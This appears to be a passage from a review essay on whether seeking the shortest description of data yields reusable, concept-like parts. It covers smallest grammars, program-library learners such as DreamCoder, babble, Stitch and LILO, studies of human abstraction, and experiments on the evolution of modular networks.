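Despite their enormous number, these grammars are mostly alike in their long units. In *Alice in Wonderland*, they all treat 89 percent of the positions in the text the same way at the top level. They differ most in long runs of spaces, where the grouping hardly matters.

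This gives some support to the idea that brevity picks out definite parts, but the test was easy. All the grammars for a text had the same list of parts, so they could differ only in where they used them. They also weren't proven to be the smallest possible. The best grammar for *Alice in Wonderland* had 37,701 symbols, compared with 41,000 for the best earlier method, and a still better method might find a different list of parts. Very long units were also rare, making up about 2 percent of the groupings in the English texts and 0.04 percent in the DNA.

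Carrascosa and colleagues warn that two grammars can have very different structures even when their sizes differ too little to matter much for compression. They suggest using statistical tests or background knowledge to pick out the meaningful parts. That would add a requirement beyond brevity, in line with the third view.

For some strings, the smallest grammars recover the pattern behind the data. Fibonacci words start with "a" and "ab", and each later word joins the previous two, giving "aba", "abaab" and "abaababa". The paper *RePair Grammars are the Smallest Grammars for Fibonacci Words* (2022) is about RePair, a method that repeatedly replaces the most common pair of neighbouring symbols with a new symbol. In the 13-letter word "abaababaabaab", replacing each "ab" with X gives XaXXaXaX, which is the previous Fibonacci word with different letters. The rules follow the way the words were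 built. But a grammar of this kind needs new rules for each level, while an ordinary program can include the rule "join the previous two words" once and apply it repeatedly.

### From small programs to large data

Nobody has seen the shortest program for a large, structured body of data. The programs that people have proved to be shortest are tiny, and tiny programs have little room for parts. Chen proves a version of this for grammars. Every string has a smallest grammar whose named parts can be matched to non-overlapping stretches of the string, so for a string of 100 characters, that grammar can have at most ten parts of ten characters or more. We can therefore infer almost nothing about a program of a billion bits from the lack of a large library of parts in a four-instruction program.

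A complete search is possible only for very short programs, so people build longer ones in pieces, as Massalin did with the eight-digit converter. If a longer program has clear parts, they may come from the way people built it.

Long programs are also likely to be far from the shortest possible. Blanchard and colleagues mention a Turing machine that halts only if Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics, contains a contradiction. One version has 748 states, and later versions have 636 and 432, although the two smaller ones were still awaiting verification in 2025. If about 40 percent of a program's states can be removed, its structure is weak evidence of what the shortest version looks like.

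The small cases are still enough to rule out the claims that shortest programs always or never have separate parts. The sign function and the Boolean axiom don't keep their parts separate, while the Busy Beaver champion uses three of its table entries to group ones and six others to rebuild the block.

A much larger program would use common patterns often enough that defining each one once would make the program shorter, but blurring the boundaries between parts could still shorten it slightly. A reasonable guess is that the main parts would be recognisable and the connections between them messy. We can't tell from the evidence how messy they would be, or whether anyone could understand one part without understanding the others.

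## What libraries learned by compression contain

Nobody can find the shortest program for a large body of data, but researchers can search a large collection of programs for subroutines that shorten it. They call this library learning, and they try to minimise the combined length of the library and all the programs rewritten to use it. The resulting libraries are big enough to contain many parts, which people can read and try on new tasks.

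### DreamCoder's cycle

Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, presented the best-known library learner. It starts with a language of basic operations and a set of tasks, each with examples of what the program should do. Wong, Ellis and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics*, describe how it works. DreamCoder repeats three steps:

1. It searches for programs that solve the tasks, guided by a neural network. One solution for a large hexagon repeatedly draws a line three units long and turns by a sixth of a circle.
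2. It looks for fragments that the solutions share, adds some of them to the library as subroutines, and rewrites the solutions to use them.
3. It writes random programs with the new library, runs them, and trains the network to guess each program from its output.

In the compression step, DreamCoder looks for the library that minimises

λ × (size of the library) + the sum of −log₂ P(program | library) over all solutions

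Here P(program | library) is the product of the probabilities of the functions in the program, so the sum is the total length of the solutions in bits. The constant λ sets the penalty for adding to the library.

Like DreamCoder, Solomonoff's 1986 design alternated between solving problems and compressing the solutions. DreamCoder adds a neural network, and the 2021 version of *DreamCoder* reports that the network and the library improve each other. Better parts make solutions easier to find, and the additional solutions reveal more parts.

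### How babble and Stitch find candidates

The compression step is computationally hard. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) prove in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* that choosing even the single best subroutine is NP-complete for very simple programs. DreamCoder takes fragments of the solutions and replaces arbitrary pieces with variables, which produces a huge number of useless candidate subroutines.

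Cao, Kunkel and colleagues (2022), in *BABBLE*, narrow the candidates with two observations. A useful subroutine must match at least two places in the programs. It should also be as specific as those places allow, because every extra input makes each call longer. Their tool, babble, finds such patterns by comparing two expressions from the outside in and putting a variable wherever they differ. For example, these two expressions draw a hexagon and an octagon by drawing one side several times, turning a little each time:

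```
scale(repeat(side(6), 6, 2π/6), 1)
scale(repeat(side(8), 8, 2π/8), 2)
```

The expressions differ at 6 and 8 in three places, which all get the same variable, and at 1 and 2 in one place, which gets another:

```
scale(repeat(side(X), X, 2π/X), Y)
```

This is a general recipe for a regular polygon with X sides and size Y. Comparing the two expressions shows that the number of sides, the number of repetitions and the turning angle depend on each other, which isn't explicit in either expression alone.

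Cao and colleagues apply this to three programs that draw pictures made of regular polygons. They measure length by the number of nodes in a program's syntax tree, which has one node for each operation or value. The three programs have 208 nodes in total. Rewriting them to use a subroutine for polygons of any size reduces the total to 72, including the nodes in the library.

That result depends on some of the original programs happening to scale a hexagon by a factor of 1, which does nothing. Removing these steps shortens the programs to 196 nodes without changing what they draw. But a compressor that looks only at how the code is written then finds a worse subroutine, which draws polygons of one fixed size. The programs have to do the scaling themselves, so the total after compression is 81 nodes, more than when the compressor starts from the original programs.

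To avoid this, babble also accepts a list of equations, such as "any figure equals itself scaled by 1". It stores all equivalent versions of the programs in a compact data structure and searches them all at once for patterns. It then recovers the better subroutine from the tidy programs, and the total is again 72.

Stitch, a tool that Matthew Bowers and colleagues developed at about the same time, searches in the other direction, starting with a pattern that matches everything and filling in details one at a time. For each partial pattern, it adds up the most that could be saved at each match. If this total is less than the saving from the best subroutine found so far, Stitch drops the pattern and all more detailed versions of it.

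As Cao and colleagues explain, Stitch is guaranteed to find the best single subroutine, but it can't use equations. The tool babble can use equations and chooses several subroutines together, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best set. Neither tool finds the shortest possible library, since even Stitch's guarantee covers only one subroutine at a time.

### Parts that people recognise

Some of the learned parts look a lot like concepts. Ellis and colleagues report that DreamCoder rediscovered the basics of vector algebra and Newton's and Coulomb's laws, building later concepts from earlier ones.

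Cao and colleagues ran babble on four collections of 250 drawings each, with these sizes in syntax-tree nodes:

| Drawings | Original | Compressed | Compressed with equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuts and bolts | 19,009 | 2,059 | 1,744 |
| Vehicles | 35,427 | 6,477 | 5,505 |
| Gadgets | 35,713 | 6,798 | 5,037 |
| Furniture | 42,936 | 10,539 | 9,417 |

In the nuts-and-bolts collection, babble found a subroutine for a polygon of any size and another that arranges copies of a shape in a ring. It found a similar ring subroutine in the vehicles. For the gadgets, it learned one part for the whole outer body and another for the dials on it. The ring subroutine is the most interesting of these, because a part that turns up in two separate collections is less likely to be a quirk of either.

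However, Cao and colleagues named these functions themselves and chose which parts to show. They left studies with other readers for future work. The examples are good evidence that compression can find recognisable parts, but we can't tell from them what fraction of a library is recognisable.

*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) added a language model to DreamCoder's cycle and used Stitch for compression. The tasks in one domain involved editing words, for instance by replacing every vowel with another letter. Many solutions contained the expression "a or e or i or o or u", so Stitch made it a subroutine. Later subroutines defined a consonant as anything that isn't a vowel, and used that definition to replace consonants.

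A search that starts with only the 26 letters would have to find the vowels among 26^5, or about 12 million, sequences of five letters. But Stitch found the expression in solutions written by a language model that had already learned what a vowel is. The grouping of the letters came from the language model, and compression added it to the library.

### Performance on unseen tasks

A concept-like part should also help with new tasks. Grand and colleagues tested this by freezing each library and running the same systematic search with it, without a language model, on tasks that had played no part in the learning. The DreamCoder in their comparison was a version that read descriptions of the training tasks and used Stitch. The average percentages of tasks solved were:

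| Library | Editing words | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting language only | 22.0 | 29.1 | 0.9 |
| DreamCoder's library | 41.6 | 91.6 | 30.6 |
| LILO's library | 64.3 | 92.6 | 41.1 |

Since the search was the same in every row, the differences come from the libraries. With the starting language, the search solves almost none of the drawing tasks within the time limit, but it solves about 31 percent with DreamCoder's library and 41 percent with LILO's. This is the best evidence in this section that parts chosen for brevity do more than shorten old programs.

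The new tasks were of the same kind as the training tasks, so the test doesn't show that the parts would help elsewhere. A library can also make a search worse. Suppose a language has ten symbols and the solution to a task is six symbols long, so there are a million sequences of that length. Adding ten useless subroutines raises the number to 20^6, or 64 million. If we instead add one subroutine that shortens the solution to three symbols, there are 11^3, or 1,331, sequences of the solution's length. Wong and colleagues saw both effects in practice, and found that DreamCoder's results varied a lot from run to run, partly because some shared fragments didn't generalise.

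### When the most compressive part is too specific

Wong and colleagues also point out that compression can produce a less general part than a programmer would choose. In the hexagon program, a programmer would probably replace both the number of sides and their length with variables. If most sides in the training tasks were three units long, DreamCoder may replace only the number of sides and leave the length fixed at three.

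We can work out when this happens by counting symbols. The hexagon program has nine: the loop and its limit, the command to move the pen, a multiplication with its two values, and a division with its two values. A call to the specific subroutine takes two symbols, its name and the number of sides, while a call to the general one takes three. Suppose the training tasks include 20 polygons with sides of length three, plus a few of other sizes. If the library has only the specific subroutine, the program has to write out the other polygons in full:

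| Polygons of other sizes | Specific subroutine | General subroutine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 67 | 69 |
| 4 | 76 | 72 |
| 10 | 130 | 90 |

The definitions are about equally long, so the table omits them. The general subroutine is the better choice once the examples include four polygons of other sizes. Favouring shorter programs therefore favours general parts, but only as general as is needed to fit the examples concisely. A learner that has seen mostly one size has no reason to allow for others, even if they are about to become common.

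Wong and colleagues tried to correct this with language. Their system takes a short description of each task, such as "large six gon", and favors subroutines that correspond to single words. They compared the best libraries learned with and without language, using a search without descriptions. With language, the proportion of unseen tasks solved rose from 27 to 33 percent for editing words, from 41 to 62 percent for drawing, and from 54 to 93 percent for scenes.

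These gains overstate how much the words improved the choice of parts, because the descriptions also helped the system solve more training tasks, which gave it more programs to compress. Wong and colleagues separately tested the preference for parts that match words by adding it to a system that already used descriptions to guide its search. The preference clearly helped in only one of the three domains, scenes, where the proportion of unseen tasks with descriptions that the system solved rose from 82 to 96 percent. The proportion rose from 80 to 82 percent for drawing and fell from 57 to 55 percent for editing words.

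### Words in text without spaces

The right library for a set of drawings is hard to identify, but for text with the spaces removed, the right parts are the words, so we can check what a learner finds. A learner can look for a lexicon that gives each entry a short code and minimizes the combined length of the lexicon and the encoded text. In 1996, Carl de Marcken ran such a learner on English. It recovered a great many words but also stored common phrases as single entries.

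Suppose a text has 100,000 words, of which one in 16 is "the" and one in 32 is "of". Their codes take 4 and 5 bits, so "of the" takes 9. If "of the" occurs 781 times, about four times as often as we would expect by chance, a single entry for the phrase has a code of about 7 bits. Once we adjust all the other codes, the new entry saves about 660 bits, far more than it takes to define. The shortest lexicon therefore includes "ofthe" as well as "of" and "the".

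Rare words have the opposite problem. Suppose "theremin" occurs in a text whose lexicon already contains "there" (9 bits) and "in" (7 bits), and a single letter takes 5 bits. The learner can then write the word as "there", "m" and "in" for 21 bits. Giving the word its own entry takes 21 bits for the spelling, plus perhaps 15 bits for each use, so it saves bits only if the word occurs at least four times. Until then, the learner splits the word into pieces that have nothing to do with its meaning.

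De Marcken's lexicons reduce the harm of fusing words, because one entry can be made of others. An entry for a phrase still records the words inside it, and a reader can choose the level that corresponds to words. But the compressor doesn't mark that level, so the reader must already know what a word is to find it.

Later work by Sharon Goldwater, Thomas Griffiths and Mark Johnson suggests a better remedy, which is to let the probability of a word depend on the word before it. They found that a learner that does this fuses far fewer common pairs than one that treats successive words as independent. In the example above, "the" follows a quarter of all uses of "of", so its code after "of" can be 2 bits long, and the two words take 7 bits without a special entry. The fused entry was a clumsy way to express a fact about word order, and it stops being useful once the learner can express that fact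 better.

### Names for the parts

DreamCoder's libraries consist of unnamed functions, which Grand and colleagues say take expertise to decipher. Names matter for more than human readers. When Grand and colleagues gave a language model the subroutines that Stitch had found, labelled only with numbers, it solved fewer tasks than with no library at all. They then had another language model look at examples of each subroutine in use and write a name and a description for it. The average percentages of unseen tasks solved were:

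| Method | Editing words | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without a library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| With unnamed subroutines | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| With named subroutines | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| Without a library, plus systematic search | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| With named subroutines, plus systematic search (LILO) | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

Names recovered some of the loss for editing words and most of it for scenes, but none for drawing. Without systematic search, the language model never did better with the library than without it. The complete system did best in all three domains, but it beat the same methods without a library by less than one point for scenes and for editing words. It led by 11 points for drawing, but its results there varied so much across three runs that the true difference could be much smaller.

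A concept-like part should be useful to other learners, but these parts often weren't. The systematic search benefited greatly from them because it had no other knowledge. The language model had learned to program from human code, where a function's name is an important clue to what it does, so a program full of functions named by number was harder for it to follow than the same program written out in full.

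The names could also be wrong. The drawing library had a subroutine for polygons that several others used, but the language model gave it a name that mentioned looping, moving and rotating, and not polygons. The model also described another subroutine as doubling a length that in fact stays constant.

### Whether people prefer shorter code

Programmers also have views about which parts belong in a library, and these can be compared with the parts that compression selects. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called MiniCode, in which a system has to combine several programs into a shared library and shorter programs that use it. The paper's method, Librarian, uses a language model to generate several rewrites of a small group of related programs. It discards any rewrite that passes fewer tests than the original and keeps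 the remaining one with the shortest description.

Four judges compared pairs of rewritten programs for 19 sets of programming-contest problems. Of three measures tested against their preferences, description length agreed best. The number of tokens, the small chunks of text that language models read, was also a reasonable guide. The third was a standard measure of how many paths a program can take.

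The study is small, and the judges were members of the research team, although they didn't know how each version had scored. They were asked to look for functions that other programs could reuse, and not to choose a version merely because its main programs were short. The agreement is more interesting because the judges were looking for concept-like parts, but they may not represent programmers in general.

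Kovačič and colleagues' definition of length matters more here than the size of their study. They reject the plain shortest program because code golf produces notoriously unreadable results. Instead, they measure a program's length by how improbable it is under a language model given the library as context. Since the model was trained on human code, a familiar idiom takes fewer bits than an ingenious trick. They note that the shortest version by this measure doesn't always have the fewest tokens.

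Measuring length with a language model goes much further than Ruthenis's proposal to measure it in Python, which hardly affects the length of a large program. The language model adds length for every unusual choice on every line, so it favors readable programs. But this preference comes from human taste in code, not from brevity alone.

Librarian reduced the description length of the contest programs by 47 percent and the number of tokens by 34 percent. Its libraries had about ten functions for each collection of 30 programs, and programs called each function about five times on average. However, 38 percent of the functions were used only once. Chen showed that in a smallest grammar, no rule other than the starting one is used only once, so these libraries can't be the shortest possible in that sense. A function used once may still lower the score if it makes the code more probable under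 the language model.

Choosing libraries by description length also helped with new problems. Kovačič and colleagues had an existing library learner, ReGAL, produce five versions of each library, and kept the shortest that passed the tests. With the same language model, the success rate on unseen tasks rose from 49 to 70 percent for simple drawings and from 90 to 95 percent for manipulating dates. Part of the gain may come from requiring libraries to pass the tests, rather than from choosing the shortest.

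### Libraries that nobody uses

Several systems ask a language model to write reusable parts without checking whether the parts shorten anything. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined two of them. LEGO-Prover writes formal mathematical proofs and stores lemmas for later use. It had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only one appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. TroVE, which answers mathematical questions by writing Python programs, learned 15 functions. Only two of them, a test for prime numbers and a test for perfect squares, were successfully reused, a total of three times in 3,201 questions.

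TroVE and LEGO-Prover had both reported better results than methods without a library, but something other than the library must have helped. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues stopped TroVE from using its library but let it make the same number of attempts at each question. It did better without the library in three of the four subjects tested. In a small test with 12 problems, LEGO-Prover solved only one fewer when each problem had its own library.

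A lemma could also be useful as an example to adapt. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) looked for this in *LLM Library Learning Fails* by measuring how much of each lemma survived in the finished proofs. LEGO-Prover did adapt lemmas for single problems, but the lemmas it retrieved were no more likely to reappear in two different solutions than lemmas it hadn't retrieved. It also used about six to fourteen times as much computation per attempt as a simpler method. In a comparison using GPT-4o on a fifth of the test problems, LEGO-Prover solved 29 percent and the simpler method solved 23 percent when both had the same number of attempts. With the same computing budget, LEGO-Prover solved 24 percent, and the difference was within the variation between runs.

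Neither system chose its parts by how much they shorten a set of programs, so these results don't count against compression. They show that a capable program-writer may not produce reusable parts even when asked to. A compressor such as Stitch can't fail in quite this way, because a part used only once saves no space. Since compression already selects for reuse within the training programs, that reuse isn't evidence that a part is a concept. Only reuse in new programs is, and measuring it requires a test like the one with frozen libraries.

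More recent coding agents, which write and test programs by themselves, show a similar pattern. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, gave agents 75 tasks in which they had to extend a program in about five stages. The agents read nearly all the relevant functions they had written in earlier stages, but the share they reused fell from 84 to 69 percent as the tasks went on. By the fifth stage, half of the programs contained a second version of something they already had. The proportion of tests passed barely changed, because tests check whether a program works, and a program with two copies of the same logic works just as well.

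In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward short programs directly. One agent writes a library from a description of what the library should do, and three other agents then use it to write new programs. The score depends on how many tests these programs pass and how simple they are, compared with expert solutions. The library's length doesn't affect the score.

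The programs scored 34.4 out of 100 with no library, 46.6 with a library written by people, and 48.9 with libraries by Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the agents. Almost all of the difference came from simplicity. The programs passed 86 percent of their tests without a library, and every library raised this by less than a point, if at all. For learners this capable, good parts make solutions shorter but don't make many more problems solvable. The much weaker search in the LILO experiment, by contrast, depended on its library.

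In 11 of the 15 tasks, the agents' libraries had essentially the same design as the human one. The agents had probably all learned from code that uses the human libraries, so this match may not be the independent agreement between learners that concepts should produce. When one agent was told to design specifically for other agents, its libraries shared fewer names with the human ones (13 percent instead of 19), and the programs written with them were simpler. The parts in the human libraries were therefore not the only good ones, or even the best for these users.

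Orlanski and colleagues also examined 810 programs that were longer than the expert solutions and failed some tests. In 64 percent of cases, the main reason for the extra code was that the library had a nearly suitable part that was too rigid or took too much code to use. The library lacked the part in only 14 percent. The fixed-size polygon has the same problem, since the part exists but doesn't have the inputs that the next program needs.

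### What the starting language provides

DreamCoder, Stitch and babble all shorten programs by defining functions. As with the grammars in earlier sections, the format guarantees separate parts, and which parts appear depends on what makes the programs shorter.

The starting functions also contain a good deal of knowledge. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the language for questions about scenes already had functions for getting an object's colour and shape, and the language for drawing had pen movements and loops. Ellis, Morales and colleagues acknowledge in *Library Learning for Neurally-Guided Bayesian Program Induction*, a forerunner of DreamCoder, that a hand-made language gives a system prior knowledge of its subject. Polygons would have been much harder to find in a language of coloured points than in one with pen movements.

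The programs can also contain the concepts. Cao and colleagues suspect that their drawings include a pointless scaling by 1 because someone generated them with a function for polygons of any size. If so, when babble found that function, it recovered a concept that a person had used to make the data rather than discovering a new one. Experts also contributed babble's equations.

Physics provides the strongest evidence that compression can find concepts. Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder numerical examples of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from exam revision sheets. They started it with a generic language that had no vectors or forces, so those concepts had to come from compressing the solutions. However, people who think in terms of vectors and forces chose the laws on those sheets. Compressing solutions for a random selection of relations between the same quantities might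 not have produced the same parts.

A richer starting language can also leave nothing to learn. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that TroVE reused so little because Python's standard libraries already contain most of what its mathematical questions have in common. A library learner finds only what its tasks repeat and its language lacks, so an almost empty library may mean that the language already contained the important concepts.

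Testing what brevity contributes by itself would require giving a compressor other ways to save space, such as copy instructions or adjusted probabilities, and checking whether it still defined the same parts. The work on text without spaces comes closest to this test. Once a learner could save bits by predicting each word from the previous one, it stored fewer phrases. Its parts became more like words, but only because someone had added a second way to describe what words have in common.

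## Whether one fixed task is enough or tasks must change

Library learners such as DreamCoder choose parts that would have shortened the solutions already found. Hernandez Cano and colleagues call this retrospective compression and contrast it with prospective compression, which chooses parts expected to shorten future solutions as well. Both methods choose much the same parts if new tasks resemble old ones, but their choices can differ when tasks change over time.

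### Saving pieces of patterns

Hernandez Cano and colleagues tested which kind of compression people use. They recruited 60 people online, 30 for each of two experiments, and asked them to rebuild black-and-white patterns on a 10-by-10 grid. Participants started with six basic shapes, such as a diagonal line and a square outline, and seven operations, such as adding two patterns or reflecting one. They could save anything they built as a "helper" and use it like a basic shape in later tasks.

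The two experiments used different sequences of patterns:

- In the first, most of the 14 patterns extended an earlier one. The first was a thick cross, the second added a square outline to it, and the third inverted the result. The best things to save were mostly finished patterns.
- In the second, the 16 patterns came in groups of four, and each group had a hidden piece in common. One pattern added a basic shape to this piece, one subtracted a shape from it, one kept only its overlap with a shape, and one inverted it before adding a shape. The best things to save were the shared pieces.

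The compression measure multiplies a helper's size (the number of shapes and operations needed to build it) by the number of solutions that contain it, not counting appearances inside another helper.

Suppose the shared piece is a diagonal cross. Building it takes four symbols: two diagonals, a reflection and an addition. Combining it with another shape takes two more. After the first task, the finished pattern scores 6 and the cross scores 4, so a retrospective learner with room for one helper saves the finished pattern. After a second task combines the cross with a different shape, the cross scores 8 and neither finished pattern scores more than 6. A learner that expected the cross to recur would have saved it during the first task.

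Hernandez Cano and colleagues compared people with six models:

| Model | What it saves after each task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No library | Nothing | Ran out of computing budget on task 7 of the first experiment and task 9 of the second |
| Greedy | The finished pattern | Failed from task 9 of the second experiment |
| Random | Randomly chosen steps | Failed the last four tasks of the first experiment |
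| Retrospective | The pieces that most shorten the solutions so far | Finished both |
| Language model | Any functions it chooses to write | Finished both |
| Language model with history | The same, but it also sees the earlier tasks | Finished both |

People rebuilt 92 percent of the patterns correctly in the first experiment and 82 percent in the second. They saved a little over one helper per task. Their solutions averaged about four steps, while the same patterns took about nine operations without helpers. The patterns became more complicated during the experiments, but people's solutions did not get noticeably longer.

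Hernandez Cano and colleagues measured how much each library of helpers would shorten the solutions to the whole sequence of tasks. In the first experiment, people's helpers and the retrospective model's helpers both came close to the best available set. In the second, people's helpers again came close, and they did better than the helpers from the retrospective model and both language models. This fits the idea that people save pieces they expect to need again.

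Hernandez Cano and colleagues showed that people outperformed certain alternatives, but they didn't build a prospective model, so they didn't show that people forecast future tasks. Someone who just likes saving simple, versatile shapes might choose the same helpers. The language models were meant to represent such preferences, but they may not match people's actual preferences.

The human library was also a composite of the helpers that participants saved most often. Pooling removes individual mistakes, so the composite may be better than a typical person's library. The score includes past tasks as well as future ones, and the gap is shown in a graph but its size isn't stated. Each experiment had 30 participants according to the main text, but according to an appendix, nine in total were excluded for not engaging with the task, leaving 26 and 25.

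### Evolution with changing goals

A history of changing tasks might favour parts that are easy to recombine, even though evolution can't plan for future tasks. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested this in 2005 by evolving logic circuits and small neural networks on a computer. The neural networks took input from a "retina" of eight pixels, four on each side, and were evolved to recognise certain patterns called objects.

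When the goal was always to report whether there was an object on both sides, the networks evolved tangled connections. Kashtan and Alon then alternated this goal with reporting whether there was an object on either side, and the networks evolved one module for each side and a small final part that combined the modules' outputs. Only this final part had to change when the goal did. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later described a simple mathematical model in which such changing goals quickly produce modules.

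Later attempts had mixed results. *Selection Theorems* (CallumMcDougall, 2022) describes a team's attempt to repeat the retina experiment. Their networks became tangled whether the goal was fixed or alternating, across a wide range of mutation rates and population sizes. The failure isn't decisive, because the team used a simpler selection rule than Kashtan and Alon and hadn't repeated the experiment with logic circuits.

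The team suggested that if the same two goals kept alternating, evolution could tune a tangled network to switch between just those two. The pair would then be much like one larger fixed task. To rule out such tuning, the team proposed drawing goals from a large set with the same subtasks and never repeating one.

Other work also suggests that changing goals produce modularity only under some conditions. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015) notes that the effect appears only when goals change at certain rates and can be absent in other types of network. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015), simulated gene networks had to match alternating targets, and modularity didn't increase under any combination of settings.

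*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) argues that modules can also evolve under unchanging demands if an organism has to meet several of them. A single genome may have to produce different patterns of gene activity in different parts of the body, and modules let it gain a new pattern without disturbing the old ones. In simulations for *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (2018), selection for a second activity pattern raised average normalised modularity from −0.16 to 2.46.

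Dorrell et al., in *Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations Depends on Task Variable Range Independence*, propose that neural activity separates into modules depending on whether the range of one task variable is independent of the others. Many tasks may therefore not be enough if their variables always vary together.

### Bacteria in variable habitats

If changing goals produce modules in nature, organisms that live in variable habitats should be more modular. Parter, Kashtan and Alon tested this in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007). They treated each bacterial species' metabolic reactions as a network and found that species from more variable habitats had more modular networks.

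Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, repeated the analysis for 115 of these species. The correlation between habitat variability and modularity was 0.31 with an old version of the reaction database and −0.03 with a newer version, which had about 59 percent more chemicals per species on average. Takemoto concluded that the earlier correlation probably came from missing reactions, though the study doesn't rule out some effect of habitat.

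Even the original correlation wouldn't show that variable habitats cause modularity. *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures* (2012) points out that species with modular metabolism may adapt more easily and so spread to more habitats. The bacterial evidence is therefore much weaker than the evidence from simulations.

### A cost on connections

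*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) found that modules could evolve under a fixed goal. It used the same kind of retina task, and the goal was always to find an object on both sides. Some populations were selected for accuracy alone, and others for both accuracy and short connections. The length penalty was the sum of the squared lengths of a network's connections, and it affected only about a quarter of the selection decisions.

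Each treatment had 50 runs of 25,000 generations, with 1,000 networks in each population. The modularity measure, Q, compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected by chance. The last two rows of the table come from additional runs, in which networks that had mastered one goal had to adapt to the other:

| Median result, except where a percentage of runs is given | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
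|---|---|---|
| Modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with separate modules for left and right | 0% | 56% |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

Clune and colleagues also searched for accurate networks with every combination of connection penalty and modularity. Perfectly accurate networks could be modular or not, so selection for accuracy alone did not favor modules. Among the perfect networks with the lowest connection penalties, a lower penalty went with greater modularity. Combining the connection penalty with changing goals produced more modularity than either did alone.

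This is strong evidence against the claim that tasks must change for modules to appear. It's less clear whether it supports the claim that brevity produces them. The networks had 106 possible connections and four possible weights for each, so listing a connection takes about nine bits. Removing connections shortens the list, and Clune and colleagues got similar results when the cost was simply the number of connections.

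But a general program doesn't have to list connections one by one. A very short program can describe a network that has every possible connection, all of weight 1. And if both halves of the retina had the same kinds of objects, a program could define one detector and use it twice, while the network would need two copies and would be penalized for the connections in both. Penalizing connections therefore encourages separate parts but not reuse. A preference for short programs does encourage reuse, though it doesn't require the parts to be separate.

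The modules also don't always correspond to anything in the task. Clune and colleagues tried a task with no natural division, which was to report whether any four pixels were on. Penalizing connections increased modularity even there, though less than in the task with two sides. Some modules must therefore result from this penalty rather than from separate subtasks.

Two follow-ups show that the effect can extend to hierarchy but isn't universal. *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2016) found that a connection cost also led to modules made of smaller modules. Without the cost, networks didn't become hierarchical even when the task was hierarchical.

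*Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) reports a different relationship between connection costs and modularity in networks evolved to forecast chaotic systems. Selection for good forecasts alone reduced connection costs, but modularity stayed within the range needed for accuracy. Within that range, connection costs and modularity were limited independently, so reducing these costs didn't make a network more modular.

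### One picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares training towards a fixed goal with a search that had none. The comparison uses a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing ones they liked. Each picture comes from a small neural network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Kumar and colleagues trained other networks by standard methods to produce exactly the same skull.

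Each neuron responds to every position in the picture, so its activity can also be displayed as a picture. The Picbreeder network builds the skull from fairly clean, reusable parts, such as one for left-right symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks fractured and entangled because they handle one regularity with several disconnected mechanisms, which also affect unrelated features. When Kumar and colleagues varied individual weights, the networks with cleaner parts were much better at changing one underlying concept at a time.

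This shows that producing the right output for one fixed task doesn't guarantee good parts. It is weaker evidence about short programs, because the training didn't search for the shortest network. A preference for short programs would discourage fracture, since repeating a mechanism takes extra bits, but it wouldn't necessarily discourage entanglement.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of changing goals. Picbreeder networks started small and grew by building on earlier networks, and people chose which ones survived. People may have preferred pictures with features they could recognise, and so selected networks that represented those features separately.

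### Simple forms without changing goals

Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, argue that evolution is inherently biased toward forms with short descriptions. Suppose a genome has 100 bits. If a simple form depends on 20 of them, the other 80 can have any values, so 2^80 genomes produce it. If a complicated form depends on 60, only 2^40 genomes produce it. Random genomes therefore produce the simple form about a trillion times as often, before natural selection acts.

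The general bound on the probability that a random genome produces a form p is

P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(p) − b)

Here K̃(p) is a practical estimate of the form's complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on how genomes develop into forms. The bound resembles Solomonoff's prior, with random genomes in place of coin flips.

Johnston and colleagues tested the idea with square tiles that stick together along matching edges. A genome specified the tiles, and every shape made of 16 tiles had the same fitness. Of the 13,079,255 such shapes, only 17 belong to the two most symmetric classes. Those 17 made up about 30 percent of the shapes that took over evolving populations, more than 200,000 times their share of all 16-tile shapes.

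They found similar preferences in natural protein complexes and RNA. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024) extends the result to biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins used to illustrate evolution.

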